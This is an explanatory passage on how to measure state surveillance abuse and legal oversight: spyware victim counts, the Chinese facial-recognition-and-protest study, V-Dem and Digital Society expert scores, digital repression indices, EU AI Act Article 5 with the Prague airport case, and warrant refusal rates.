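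An index can reduce this problem by listing official and forensic counts in separate columns and never ranking one country's official count against another's forensic count. The gap between a forensic count of three and an official count of 578 also gives a rough idea of how large the hidden total can be. But it doesn't justify multiplying every forensic count by 200, because detection depends on how many phones researchers examined, which varies enormously.

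### One victim is not one unit of harm

The Polish services watched 578 people, but that count does not show how many of the cases were abuse. Some targets may have been suspected terrorists or spies whose surveillance would pass all four tests, while others were elected officials. The Independent reported that the prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, called the scale "shocking and depressing" but kept the names confidential.

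Someone with access to the files could estimate the number of abuses by drawing 100 of the 578 at random and applying the four questions to each. If 40 failed, the best estimate would be 231 abuses, with a margin of error of about 50. That figure would be far more useful than 578 and would not reveal any names.

Abuses also differ in severity. A failed infection attempt is less serious than months of access to a reporter's messages, which may also expose hundreds of the reporter's contacts. For each victim, coders can record whether the attack succeeded, how long it lasted, what the operator took and what happened to the person afterwards, such as arrest or exile. Combining these into one severity score would require contestable weights, as the German surveillance barometer does. It is simpler to publish separate totals for, say, attempts, infections and infections followed by an arrest.

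### When surveillance prevents the protest

The hardest problem, which better detection and disclosure would not solve, is that effective surveillance can reduce the number of abuses there are to count. In a hypothetical city, 10,000 people join a protest and the police arrest 200 of them, or 2 percent. The police then install facial recognition. Most people now expect the police to identify them, so only 1,000 turn up at the next protest, and the police arrest 100 of them, or 10 percent. Anyone counting arrests would report an improvement because the number has halved, even though each protester's risk of arrest is five times higher and 9,000 people have stayed at home.

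The best evidence that this happens comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They took the reports from GDELT, the same news database they later used to study imports. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with facial recognition firms. The researchers then compared prefectures (the administrative level below the province) quarter by quarter.

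Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in contracts the next quarter, with a standard error of 0.04. But something else, such as a local economic shock, might cause both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore used only the part of unrest they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people protest but presumably not what the police were already planning to buy. An algorithm chose the predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. That is probably too high, because the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24.

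To find out whether the technology then reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues could not simply compare prefectures with more and less of it, because the police buy it where unrest is already high. Instead they asked whether bad days for the police were less bad in prefectures that already had more facial recognition:

unrest = β₁ × (past AI purchases) + β₂ × (weather that favours unrest) + β₃ × (both multiplied together) + controls + error

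β₂ is 0.92, so where the police have an average stock of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather brings 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. β₃ is −0.23. Where the stock is one standard deviation higher, the same weather therefore brings only 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. A larger stock of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduces the effect by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect.

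The standard error of β₃ is 0.115, which leaves the main estimate just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though two of the four versions pass it. The economists also ran a check using AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks. If well-run local governments bought more technology and also had less unrest, this AI should have appeared to reduce unrest too. Its estimate was −0.04, with a standard error of 0.03, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The check is reassuring but not decisive, because the difference between −0.23 and −0.04 is only about one and a half times its standard error, if the two estimates are treated as independent.

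Censorship could also distort the results, because all the unrest data come from news reports. If police forces that buy facial recognition become better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if people protested as much as before. Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats show similar patterns despite differing in political sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. They also do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

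### Signs of control on quiet streets

The simplest correction is to divide arrests by the number of protesters. In the invented city, total arrests fell from 200 to 100, but the arrest rate rose from 2 to 10 percent. Crowd estimates are rough, but even a 50 percent error could not hide a fivefold increase. The rate fails only when deterrence is complete, because there are then no protesters to divide by. Expert scores of repression can mislead in the same way as arrest totals if coders judge a country mainly by the arrests they read about.

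A researcher can also look for protests that one would normally expect but that did not happen. The Chinese study used weather to do this, and a sudden rise in food or fuel prices could be used elsewhere. It would be a sign of control if such shocks used to cause protests in two cities but stopped doing so only in the one whose police had bought facial recognition. The evidence would be stronger if residents' grievances had not changed, since a government can also prevent protests by compensating people for higher prices.

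Researchers can still see purchasing and staffing records when they can't see protests. In China, purchases of facial recognition and cameras both rose in the quarter after unrest. Police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Contracts can also show how many people a system is meant to cover. In August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a facial recognition system to cover at least 30 million people, when the whole province had well under 40 million. None of this proves abuse, but a contract signed just after a protest is a good reason to look for it.

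Police often act before a protest begins. Coders can also record home visits, travel bans and detentions in the days before a planned march or a political anniversary, and check whether the people targeted had broken any law. Where a court or an inspector can see the watchlist, the share of entries that concern political activity would be more informative than any count of arrests.

The most direct evidence would come from people who avoided protests out of fear. Privacy International describes a "chilling effect", in which fear of reprisal spreads from the people under surveillance to whole communities. Asking about this openly is risky where the fear is justified, but survey researchers can use a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I have avoided a protest because the police might identify me." Each person reports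 only how many statements are true of them, so nobody reveals their answer about protests. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 percent of people have avoided a protest for this reason.

With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be around nine percentage points, so the method can detect widespread fear but not small changes from year to year. Respondents must also believe the survey is anonymous. In a closed autocracy, the people most afraid of the cameras may refuse to take part, which would make the estimate too low.

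## Using expert scores from democracy indices

When an agency publishes no records and residents are afraid to answer surveys, researchers can still use expert coding, in which country specialists answer fixed questions on a fixed scale. V-Dem, the Gothenburg project behind the four regime types, draws on more than 4,200 experts, and some of its questions concern digital surveillance. The scores cover nearly every country, including those with no search logs, court rulings or tested phones. But they are informed opinions, so their value depends on what the experts know and how V-Dem combines their answers.

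### From five opinions to one score

About five experts usually answer each question for a country, working independently. The question on government monitoring of social media, for example, has five options, ranging from 0 (the government watches virtually all content) to 4 (it watches no political content or almost none). A higher number means less surveillance.

A simple average of the answers would mislead if experts understood the options differently. One expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly", as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, put it. Their model treats the true level of surveillance in a country as a latent variable, z. Each expert perceives z with some error, then turns that perception into an answer using personal thresholds, τ:

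perception = z + error

answer = k if τₖ < perception ≤ τₖ₊₁

If an expert's typical error is σ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of answer k is

Φ((τₖ₊₁ − z)/σ) − Φ((τₖ − z)/σ).

Suppose two invented experts, Ana and Ben, have these thresholds:

| | Between 0 and 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
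| Ben | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ana and Ben both rate a country whose true position is 0.7, and both perceive it correctly. Ana answers 3 ("limited" surveillance) and Ben answers 2 ("somewhat comprehensive"). If Ana had rated this country and Ben an identical neighbour, comparing their raw answers would wrongly suggest that the neighbour had more surveillance. Under the model, Ana's 3 means a position between 0.5 and 1.5, and Ben's 2 means one between 0 and 1, so both answers fit any position between 0.5 and 1.

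The experts may also differ in reliability. If Ana's typical error is 0.5 and Ben's is 1, Ana would give this country a 3 about 60 percent of the time, while Ben would give it a 2 only 38 percent of the time. The model therefore gives Ana's answers more weight.

To estimate each expert's thresholds, V-Dem needs experts to rate the same cases. Some experts rate a second country, but few know several countries well, so since 2016 V-Dem has also asked experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert repeatedly rates these lower than another does, the model treats the difference as a difference in thresholds. Where few experts have rated the same cases, the estimates stay closer to the experts' average answers.

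V-Dem publishes a median estimate for each country and year, with an interval that has a 68 percent probability of containing the true value. It advises that if two intervals do not overlap, measurement error does not explain the difference. This rule is lenient, because two countries with equal true values and equal, independent errors would have non-overlapping intervals about one time in six. Rankings of countries by surveillance should therefore require a larger gap between scores.

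The interval also doesn't reflect errors that all the experts share. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model largely assumes there is no systematic bias beyond differences in thresholds. Experts who rely on the same news coverage may agree closely and still be wrong, so reporting bias can affect expert scores as well as adoption counts.

Outsiders can't easily check for such errors, because V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, proposes using language models to gather background information with references for each country and year, and having the experts verify it.

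### What a government can do and what it does

The Digital Society Project uses V-Dem's experts and methods to study politics on the internet and social media. Its survey has about 35 questions and covers 2000 to 2025 (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Society Survey Codebook*). For two activities, it measures capability, which the project calls capacity, separately from practice.

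| Activity | Can the government do it? | Does the government do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | 0 (no sites) to 3 (any site) | 0 (extremely often) to 4 (never or almost never) |
| Cutting off internet access | 0 (no connections) to 4 (all or almost all) | 0 (extremely often) to 4 (never or almost never) |
| Monitoring political content on social media | No question | 0 (virtually all content) to 4 (none or almost none) |

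For capacity, experts rate what a government can do, "independent of whether it actually does so in practice". A higher number means more capability in the middle column but less repression in the last column, so an analyst has to reverse one of the scales before comparing them.

Monitoring is the closest of these activities to AI surveillance, but the survey has no question about governments' capacity to do it. The survey therefore cannot show whether a government that does not monitor social media is restrained or just lacks the software. The monitoring scale also measures how comprehensive surveillance is, regardless of its purpose or legality. Police who read public posts to plan traffic for a march could get the same score as police who compile lists of critics.

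Experts also rate how likely the authorities are to arrest someone who posts political content against the government. The Digital Society Project's *Social Media Monitoring & Arrests* finds that such an arrest would be likely or highly likely in 37 percent of countries. It also finds that this rating is highly correlated with the one for monitoring across countries, and concludes that governments that monitor closely are likely to follow up with arrests. But because arrests are visible and monitoring usually isn't, an expert who hears of many arrests may infer that the government monitors a great deal, which would produce the same correlation.

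Users should also check how many experts answered each question. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using a score based on three or fewer experts, and the dataset gives the number for every country, year and question.

### Inside the Digital Repression Index

Feldstein, who created the AIGS index, also combines the Digital Society Project's scores into a repression index and a capacity index. The latest version, Feldstein's (2026) *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, came out in January 2026 and covers 2004 to 2024.

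| Repression (eight variables) | Capacity (four variables) |
|---|---|
| Blocking websites | Ability to block websites |
| Shutting down the internet | Ability to shut down the internet |
| Shutting down social media | Cyber security |
| Censoring social media | Ability to regulate online content |
| Monitoring social media | |
| Arrests for political content | |
| False information spread at home by the government | |
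| False information spread at home by political parties | |

Feldstein combines the variables in each column by factor analysis, a method that looks for a common quantity behind several correlated measurements. In its simplest form,

variable = loading × common factor + a part specific to that variable.

If governments that block websites also tend to make arrests and censor posts, the analysis attributes this shared pattern to one factor, which Feldstein calls digital repression. Variables that follow the pattern closely have high loadings and more influence on the score. Combining eight variables also cancels some of the random error in each.

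The index is limited as a measure of surveillance because only one of its eight variables is about surveillance, and factor analysis leaves out any variation that variable does not share with the other seven. Suppose, for simplicity, that all eight have equal weight and are measured in standard deviations from the world average. A government that is 2 above average on monitoring and average on everything else scores 2/8, or 0.25. One that is average on monitoring and 1 above average on the other seven scores 7/8, or about 0.88. The index would rank the second government as far more repressive, even though the first watches its citizens much more closely.

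Some of the other variables also fit poorly. The question about false information from political parties covers all major parties, so lies told by the opposition can raise a country's repression score. The cyber security variable measures the ability to defend against attacks, so a government that protects its hospitals' networks well will appear more capable of digital repression. None of the 12 variables covers cameras, facial recognition or spyware. The monitoring score, used separately and with its interval, is better for comparing surveillance itself.

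### Restraint and repression on a small budget

Separating capacity from practice, even imperfectly, shows differences that a count of adopters cannot. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) built similar indices from the Digital Society Project's data for 2000 to 2018. Their repression index has six variables; it omits arrests and false information but includes the use of state-controlled social media. When they divided countries into democracies and dictatorships, they found that dictatorships had only slightly more capacity but used far more digital repression.

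Eritrea and Tajikistan repressed more than their capacity would predict. Frantz and colleagues explain that basic methods such as internet shutdowns need little technology. Democracies tended to repress less than their capacity would predict.

Both indices are standardised, so zero is roughly the average country's score on each. A country that scores 0.6 on repression and 0.2 on capacity is further above average in repression than in capacity. Such scores do not show that dictatorships do more than they are able to. Because both indices average about zero, if dictatorships as a group score higher on repression than on capacity, democracies must on average score lower. This means the "restraint" of democracies and the "excess" of dictatorships are largely the same finding.

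Researchers disagree about whether democracies or autocracies have more capacity. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint that uses Feldstein's index, finds that democracies have more but generally exercise restraint, except under illiberal leaders. Feldstein's capacity index has the same four variables as that of Frantz and colleagues, so the disagreement probably comes from the years covered, the weights or the classification of regimes. Frantz and colleagues found only a small gap in capacity, so a modest change in any of these could reverse it. The large gap in repression is more robust, and both studies report restraint in democracies.

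Frantz and colleagues also used the data to test whether digital repression prevents protest. In the average year, 58 percent of dictatorships had at least one protest. A one-unit rise in digital repression, a little more than a standard deviation, lowered the probability of a protest the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. This agrees with the evidence from Chinese prefectures that successful control can leave fewer protests, and so fewer arrests, to count. Digital repression also rose with torture and political killings, which suggests that dictatorships use it alongside violence rather than in place of it.

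Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, looked for combinations of conditions that lead to high scores on Feldstein's index in 83 non-democracies. He used qualitative comparative analysis, which gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets each condition. A combination counts as sufficient if the countries that meet it also consistently score high on the index.

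Widespread use of digital technology was neither necessary nor sufficient for high repression. Three combinations were sufficient, and all of them included a history of repression:

- a history of repression and high digital uptake, as in Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan
- a history of repression and close ties to other autocracies, as in Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe
- a history of repression and a government that makes little claim to rule by law, as in Chad and Eritrea

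Chad, Eritrea, South Sudan and Turkmenistan had low digital uptake but belonged to groups with consistently high repression. Singapore, Malaysia and Jordan had high uptake, but their group was not consistently linked to high repression.

This is useful evidence against judging repression by technology, but Daminov's measures weaken it. He measured digital uptake by the share of residents on social media. A government that blocks social media lowers that share, so repression can make a country look technologically weak. The share also doesn't show what equipment the police own. He measured past repression by Freedom House's civil liberties scores from the previous five years. Those scores depend partly on whether people can discuss politics without fear of surveillance, so they already include some of the outcome they are meant to explain.

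### Surveillance in Freedom on the Net

Freedom House's annual survey *Freedom on the Net* has a separate question on state surveillance. It rates each country's internet freedom from 0 to 100, with higher scores for freer countries. In recent editions, 21 questions have covered obstacles to access (25 points), limits on content (35) and violations of users' rights (40). Three of the questions on users' rights concern privacy:

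| Question | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Does state surveillance of internet activities infringe on privacy? | 6 |
| Does data collection by companies infringe on privacy? | 6 |
| Does the government restrict anonymity or encryption? | 4 |

The first question comes closer to measuring abuse than the Digital Society Project's monitoring scale, because analysts judge whether surveillance violates a right as well as how extensive it is. But state surveillance accounts for only 6 of the survey's 100 points. A country could lose 3 of those points because its police began scanning everyone's posts, gain 4 for cheaper internet access, and finish with a higher total. The score for that question is therefore better than the total for studying surveillance. It still combines law, practice and oversight, so finding out why it changed requires reading the written country report.

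Freedom House uses a different method from V-Dem. It trains one expert or organisation per country to write a report and propose scores, and experts then meet to make the scores consistent across countries. *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?* (Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler, 2023) describes this process and notes that the reports cite evidence for particular incidents, which V-Dem's scores do not. However, the survey covers only around 70 countries, and its scores have no uncertainty intervals because they are agreed in a meeting.

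### The case for countable indicators

Political scientists have argued over whether expert scores can be trusted even for measuring democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) compared these scores with objective indicators, which need no expert judgement, such as whether governments lose elections. The expert scores showed a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, but the objective indicators showed little sign of one.

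Little and Meng considered two explanations for why expert scores showed a decline in democracy that objective indicators did not. Leaders may have begun to weaken democracy in subtle ways that the objective indicators don't capture, or experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of alarming news coverage. Little and Meng did not rule out a decline that only experts could detect, but found that the evidence did not justify claiming one. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that they leaned towards expert bias as at least part of the explanation.

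V-Dem researchers replied to Little and Meng in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that anyone measuring democracy has to balance covering the whole concept against the risk of bias. An election result is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the ruling party intimidated journalists before the vote. Little and Meng had also suggested that experts based in the United States might be influenced by its media. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) replied for Freedom House that this does not describe most of its analysts.

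*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable indicators to predict the expert scores. It found some decline in democracy, but later and milder than some of the original indices showed.

Experts can consider secret surveillance practices that no official count includes, but that secrecy also makes their errors hard to catch. Internet censorship is one of the few areas where their scores can be checked, because outsiders can test whether a website loads or a country has gone offline. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler compared data from V-Dem and Freedom House with data from Access Now, a digital rights group that confirms each shutdown through local volunteers, companies or the media. Their comparison covered 325 combinations of country and year between 2016 and 2020.

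| | Internet shutdowns | Social media blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources agreed | 64% | 58% |
| Only V-Dem reported censorship | 19% | 14% |
| Only Freedom House reported censorship | 3% | 6% |
| Only Access Now reported censorship | 1% | 1% |
| Both expert sources reported censorship, but Access Now did not | 9% | 17% |

Some of the cases that only V-Dem reported were probably errors. In Venezuela in 2019, the government blocked social media, and V-Dem's experts seem to have counted this as a shutdown of the whole internet. But V-Dem was also the only source to record a block on social media apps in Lebanon that year, which news reports confirm. Part of the disagreement also arose because the comparison treated every V-Dem answer except "never or almost never" as censorship. When Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler treated "rarely" as no censorship too, agreement among the sources rose by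 6 to 14 percentage points.

Access Now's errors were mostly missed shutdowns in closed countries. Of the 30 shutdowns that both expert sources reported but Access Now did not, 20 were in North Africa, the Middle East or Central Asia, where few journalists or volunteers can confirm a shutdown. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler therefore recommend that aid donors use confirmed events, because donors must justify cutting a government's funding. They recommend expert scores for campaigners who would rather risk a false accusation than miss a repressive government.

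Surveillance is harder to verify than censorship. A volunteer can test whether a website is blocked, but not whether a police officer is reading someone's posts. Experts' scores for monitoring are therefore unlikely to be more accurate than their scores for shutdowns, and may well be less accurate. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, proposes treating objectivity as coherence among measures, which suggests comparing expert scores with search logs, contracts and victim counts where these exist. Agreement among these sources is informative only if they do not share the same bias.

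### Scores that assume the answer

Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler also found signs that experts may score a country on its general freedom when they lack specific knowledge. In V-Dem's data, internet shutdowns are almost as common in 2000 as in recent years, although other research suggests they were very rare before 2011. The experts coded the years before 2018 in retrospect, and an expert unsure whether a dictatorship had cut off the internet in 2000 might reasonably have guessed that it had.

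The same habit would explain why the six variables in Frantz and colleagues' repression index are so closely related (their reliability is 0.94, where 1 is the maximum). Repressive governments may use all the methods together, or experts may form one overall impression of a government and repeat it in each answer. Experts also know how a year ended when they score it, so the outcome of a protest can affect that year's score. Tunisia's recorded digital repression, for example, fell sharply in 2011, after protesters overthrew President Ben Ali. Frantz and colleagues therefore used repression scores from the year before each protest.

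If experts rely partly on a country's reputation when they score its surveillance, it is circular to use their scores to test whether autocracies abuse surveillance more than democracies do. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy both have a true surveillance level of 50 out of 100. Based on reputation alone, experts would expect 10 for the democracy and 90 for the autocracy. If they give equal weight to evidence and reputation, they will score the democracy at 30 and the autocracy at 70. A researcher would then find a 40-point gap that comes entirely from the experts' assumptions.

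Regime type and digital repression also overlap by definition. V-Dem's regime types depend partly on freedom of expression, and Feldstein's index includes censorship and arrests for political posts. A government that jails people for their posts is therefore likely to score as both less democratic and more digitally repressive, regardless of how it uses surveillance cameras.

Such scores can still be useful. A journalist deciding whether to take a phone to an unfamiliar country needs the best available guess about the risk, and regime type may improve that guess. But a researcher testing whether regime type predicts abuse needs evidence that doesn't depend on regime type, such as court findings, victim counts or audited watchlists. Classifying regimes by their elections alone, leaving out freedom of expression, would also help.

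The other major limit is that no scored question in either survey isolates AI. An agency where fifty officers read posts by hand could receive the same monitoring score as one whose software scans millions. New questions could separate capacity from practice, as the Digital Society Project does. The first could be "Can the police in the capital identify a stranger from street cameras within a day?" and the second "How often did they do so at peaceful political gatherings in the past year?" Experts would have to cite a source or answer "unknown".

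V-Dem could use its imaginary countries to test how much experts rely on a country's reputation. Half the experts would read about a democracy whose police scan faces at protests, and the other half about an autocracy whose police do the same under the same law. If the second group gave a worse score for surveillance, the difference would measure how much the word "autocracy" had affected their judgement.

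## Measuring legal constraint and oversight

Counting the countries that have a data protection or surveillance law would be a poor way to compare legal constraint, though it is the easiest. It would repeat the mistake of counting adopters, because it would show only that a legislature had passed a law, not what the law allows or whether the police obey it. Russia has had a personal data law since 2006, so it would score the same as Denmark, even though Moscow police used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester in 2019.

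A better measure covers both the law as written and how agencies apply it. These can differ even where oversight is well established. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of covert powers by about 600 public authorities. These powers include obtaining communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. A 2018 code of practice included a rule against authorities inviting telecoms companies to hand over these data under exemptions in data protection law. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) reports that MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, interpreted this rule more loosely than the commissioner did. He ruled against them but accepted that following the rule strictly would be unworkable. A new code without the rule came into force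 in June 2025.

A coder who read only the new code would miss both the old rule and the breach. The number of breaches counted might also fall after 2025, because the same conduct would no longer break the code.

### Coding the written law

Coders should assess one technology at a time, because a country can have detailed rules on wiretaps and none on facial recognition. Seven questions cover the main limits a law can set.

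| Feature | Question |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a law authorise this particular technology or power, rather than policing in general? |
| Purposes | Does the law give a closed list of purposes or crimes? |
| Prior authorisation | Must someone outside the agency approve each use in advance, and who? |
| Targets | Does the law limit whom the agency may search for or put on a watchlist? |
| Retention | Does the law say when the agency must delete the data? |
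| Notice | Must the authorities eventually tell people that they were watched? |
| National security | Do the same rules bind the intelligence services? |

Coders answer "yes", "partly" or "no". They also record the article they relied on and the date it took effect, so that others can check the answer and see what the law was before any later amendment.

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the sheet because it has specific rules on live facial recognition, which it calls real-time remote biometric identification. Article 5 bans its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), a commentary by Czech lawyers, sets them out:

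- searching for missing people, or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even under an exception, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, they must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours.

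The ban has applied since February 2025 and was still in force in late 2026. It covers only the use of these systems, as Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices*, so a police force can buy one without breaking it. A country could therefore be a documented adopter of a system that its police are not allowed to use. The Act also treats searches of recorded footage separately from live identification, and Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) examines this distinction. Each member state needs its own law before its police can use the exceptions. Giving all 27 members the same score for having the AI Act would hide the difference between a state that permits all three exceptions and one that permits none.

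The table applies the sheet to Article 5 and, for a country outside the EU, to British rules on communications data.

| Feature | EU: live facial recognition by police | UK: communications data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Partly: Article 5 sets limits, but national law must permit the use | Yes: Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
| Purposes | Yes: three exceptions | Partly: seven purposes, some as broad as "economic well-being" |
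| Prior authorisation | Yes: a court or independent authority, except in emergencies | Partly: IPCO approves most requests, but not urgent or some national security ones |
| Targets | Partly: "specifically targeted" people, a phrase open to interpretation | Partly: requests can concern victims and witnesses as well as suspects |
| Retention | Partly: deletion if a court rejects an emergency use, but no general time limit | Partly: rules require safeguards, but police forces keep different schedules |
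| Notice | No requirement in Article 5 | Partly: only after a serious error |
| National security | No: the Act exempts systems used only for national security | Partly: IPCO inspects the agencies, but they have a separate approval route |

The columns cover different powers, so they do not show whether the EU or Britain is stricter overall. IPCO oversees covert surveillance, so it does not approve the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition vans, which scan faces openly. A full comparison would need a column for each technology in each country.

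### Prague airport and the AI Act

The Czech police provided the first test of Article 5. They had used live facial recognition at Prague's Václav Havel Airport since 2018, according to *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's Czech member, Iuridicum Remedium, raised concerns in 2021 and complained to the data protection authority. The cameras kept running during the authority's inspection, which took almost four years and confirmed that the police had violated data protection law.

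From February 2025 the police also needed a court's approval under the AI Act, but they kept the system on without it until August. EDRi's article presents the shutdown as the end of biometric surveillance at the airport, while Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* calls it a suspension.

The shutdown is better described as a suspension. In December 2025 the system's administrator applied to the High Court in Prague, which granted permission by the end of the year. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* summarises the court's reasons: the cameras would cover only busy points in the airport, staff would check every match, and ordinary recordings or extra border checks could not identify people as quickly and accurately. According to Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport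 under strict limits* (2026), the system was still off in late February 2026 while the police prepared to restart it. The permit can last up to 12 months, and the system stores data for 90 days.

An index that recorded Prague as "system stopped" would therefore be misleading, and one that recorded it as "authorised by a court" would omit six months of use without the required approval. A better index would record when each use was lawful, unlawful, suspended or authorised, and who made each decision. The police suspended the system themselves and cited the change in the law, so the case is better evidence that the AI Act changed what the police did than that the Czech regulator could enforce the older rules.

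Coders could also disagree about whether the permitted system meets Article 5. The court accepted that the system was targeted because it looks for people in a police database, but it has to scan every passing face to find them. If "specifically targeted individual" means one named person whom a judge has considered, a database of wanted people does not qualify. Outsiders cannot easily check the other conditions either, because the Czech lawyers report that the number of cameras, their locations and the exact length of the permit are secret, although the judges saw the full file. When the permit expires, the police will have to apply again, and the court will then assess the system's effects.

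EDRi's article also describes a second Czech police facial recognition system, separate from the one at the airport, that compares pictures of unidentified people with about 20 million identity card and passport photographs. Police use it after the event, so a coding sheet for live identification would not cover it.

### What a refusal rate means

The share of requests that judges or commissioners refuse is an ambiguous measure of oversight, because a low share is consistent with both weak and rigorous review. In 2015 American judges refused none of the 4,148 wiretap orders that police requested, which The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) called "overwhelming deference". British commissioners also refuse very few requests, but IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* takes this as a sign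 that authorities prepare their applications carefully and commissioners review them rigorously.

Suppose two judges each receive 100 applications. The first receives one unlawful application and refuses it. The second receives ten unlawful ones and refuses only one of them. Both refuse 1 percent of their applications, but the second has approved nine unlawful ones.

An independent reviewer with security clearance could tell these judges apart by rereading a random sample of approved applications. In a sample of 200 from a much larger set, the reviewer would expect about 18 unlawful approvals from the second judge and none from the first. Finding none in 200 would be good evidence that the true share of unlawful approvals was below about 1.5 percent. The reviewer could publish the result without disclosing any case, and it would reveal far more than the refusal rate.

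Refusal rates also depend on what an overseer can do besides refusing. The TIB, a Dutch board whose approval the intelligence services need before using their most intrusive powers, declares a deficient request unlawful, and the service can then submit a better one. IPCO's staff can return a communications data request for more work without rejecting it.

| Overseer | Decisions | Refused | Sent back or queried |
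|---|---|---|---|
| British judicial commissioners, 2024 | 7,215 | 13 (0.2%) | 93 queried (1.3%) |
| IPCO staff, communications data, 2024 | 320,539 | 65 (0.02%) | 29,129 returned (9.1%) |
| TIB, 2025 | 4,615 | 60 remained blocked (1.3%) | 206 ruled unlawful at first (4.5%) |
| American judges, wiretaps, 2015 | 4,148 | 0 | Not reported |

The first row combines the powers for which IPCO reports refusals by judicial commissioners, the senior judges who review warrants. IPCO's staff refused few requests for communications data, but they sent back one in eleven, so the refusal rate alone understates their scrutiny. The reasons they recorded for sending requests back included serious ones, such as doubts about necessity or proportionality (30 percent), and clerical ones, such as problems with dates and times (10 percent).

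A high rate can also mislead. The share of requests that the TIB found unlawful rose from 3.6 percent in 2024 to 4.5 percent in 2025, partly because the services had become careless. In the board's view, more than a quarter of its rulings against the AIVD, the civilian service, could have been avoided, for example where information was missing. It linked these avoidable rulings to choices, mainly by the AIVD, that had reduced internal legal checks. Other rulings concerned matters of principle, including the services' wish to use intrusive powers against people who posed no threat themselves but might have information about someone who did.

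Refusals, returns and approvals after revision are therefore best published separately, with the reasons and the legal power involved. British commissioners refused 3 of 144 requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client privilege, but only 1 of 3,059 interception warrants. A combined refusal rate would mostly reflect how many warrants the agencies had requested.

American law requires the courts' administrators to report how many wiretap orders judges grant and deny. The main text of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives 1,735 authorisations and 1,242 extensions but no number of denials. Prosecutors had supplied no matching data for 329 of the authorisations, or 19 percent. The report also leaves out submissions that failed quality checks and all wiretaps under the foreign intelligence law. The Drug Enforcement Administration cleared a backlog of cases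 in 2024, which made the fall in reported wiretaps in 2025 look larger.

### Inspections, expertise and access

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement agencies and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. The total counts each team's visit separately, so two teams visiting one police force count as two inspections. IPCO now uses written assessments from local councils to decide whether to inspect each council remotely or in person. An overseer could therefore raise its total by making visits shorter or doing more of them remotely.

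Whether agencies act on inspection findings matters more than how many inspections take place. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has repeatedly complained about the ageing computer system that police use to manage intercepted material. The Home Office planned to launch a replacement in 2020, postponed it to 2025/26, and in July 2024 told IPCO that it would no longer provide a central one. Another inspection that repeated the complaint would increase the number of inspections without fixing the system. An index should therefore also report the share of recommendations that agencies carry out within a set period, such as two years.

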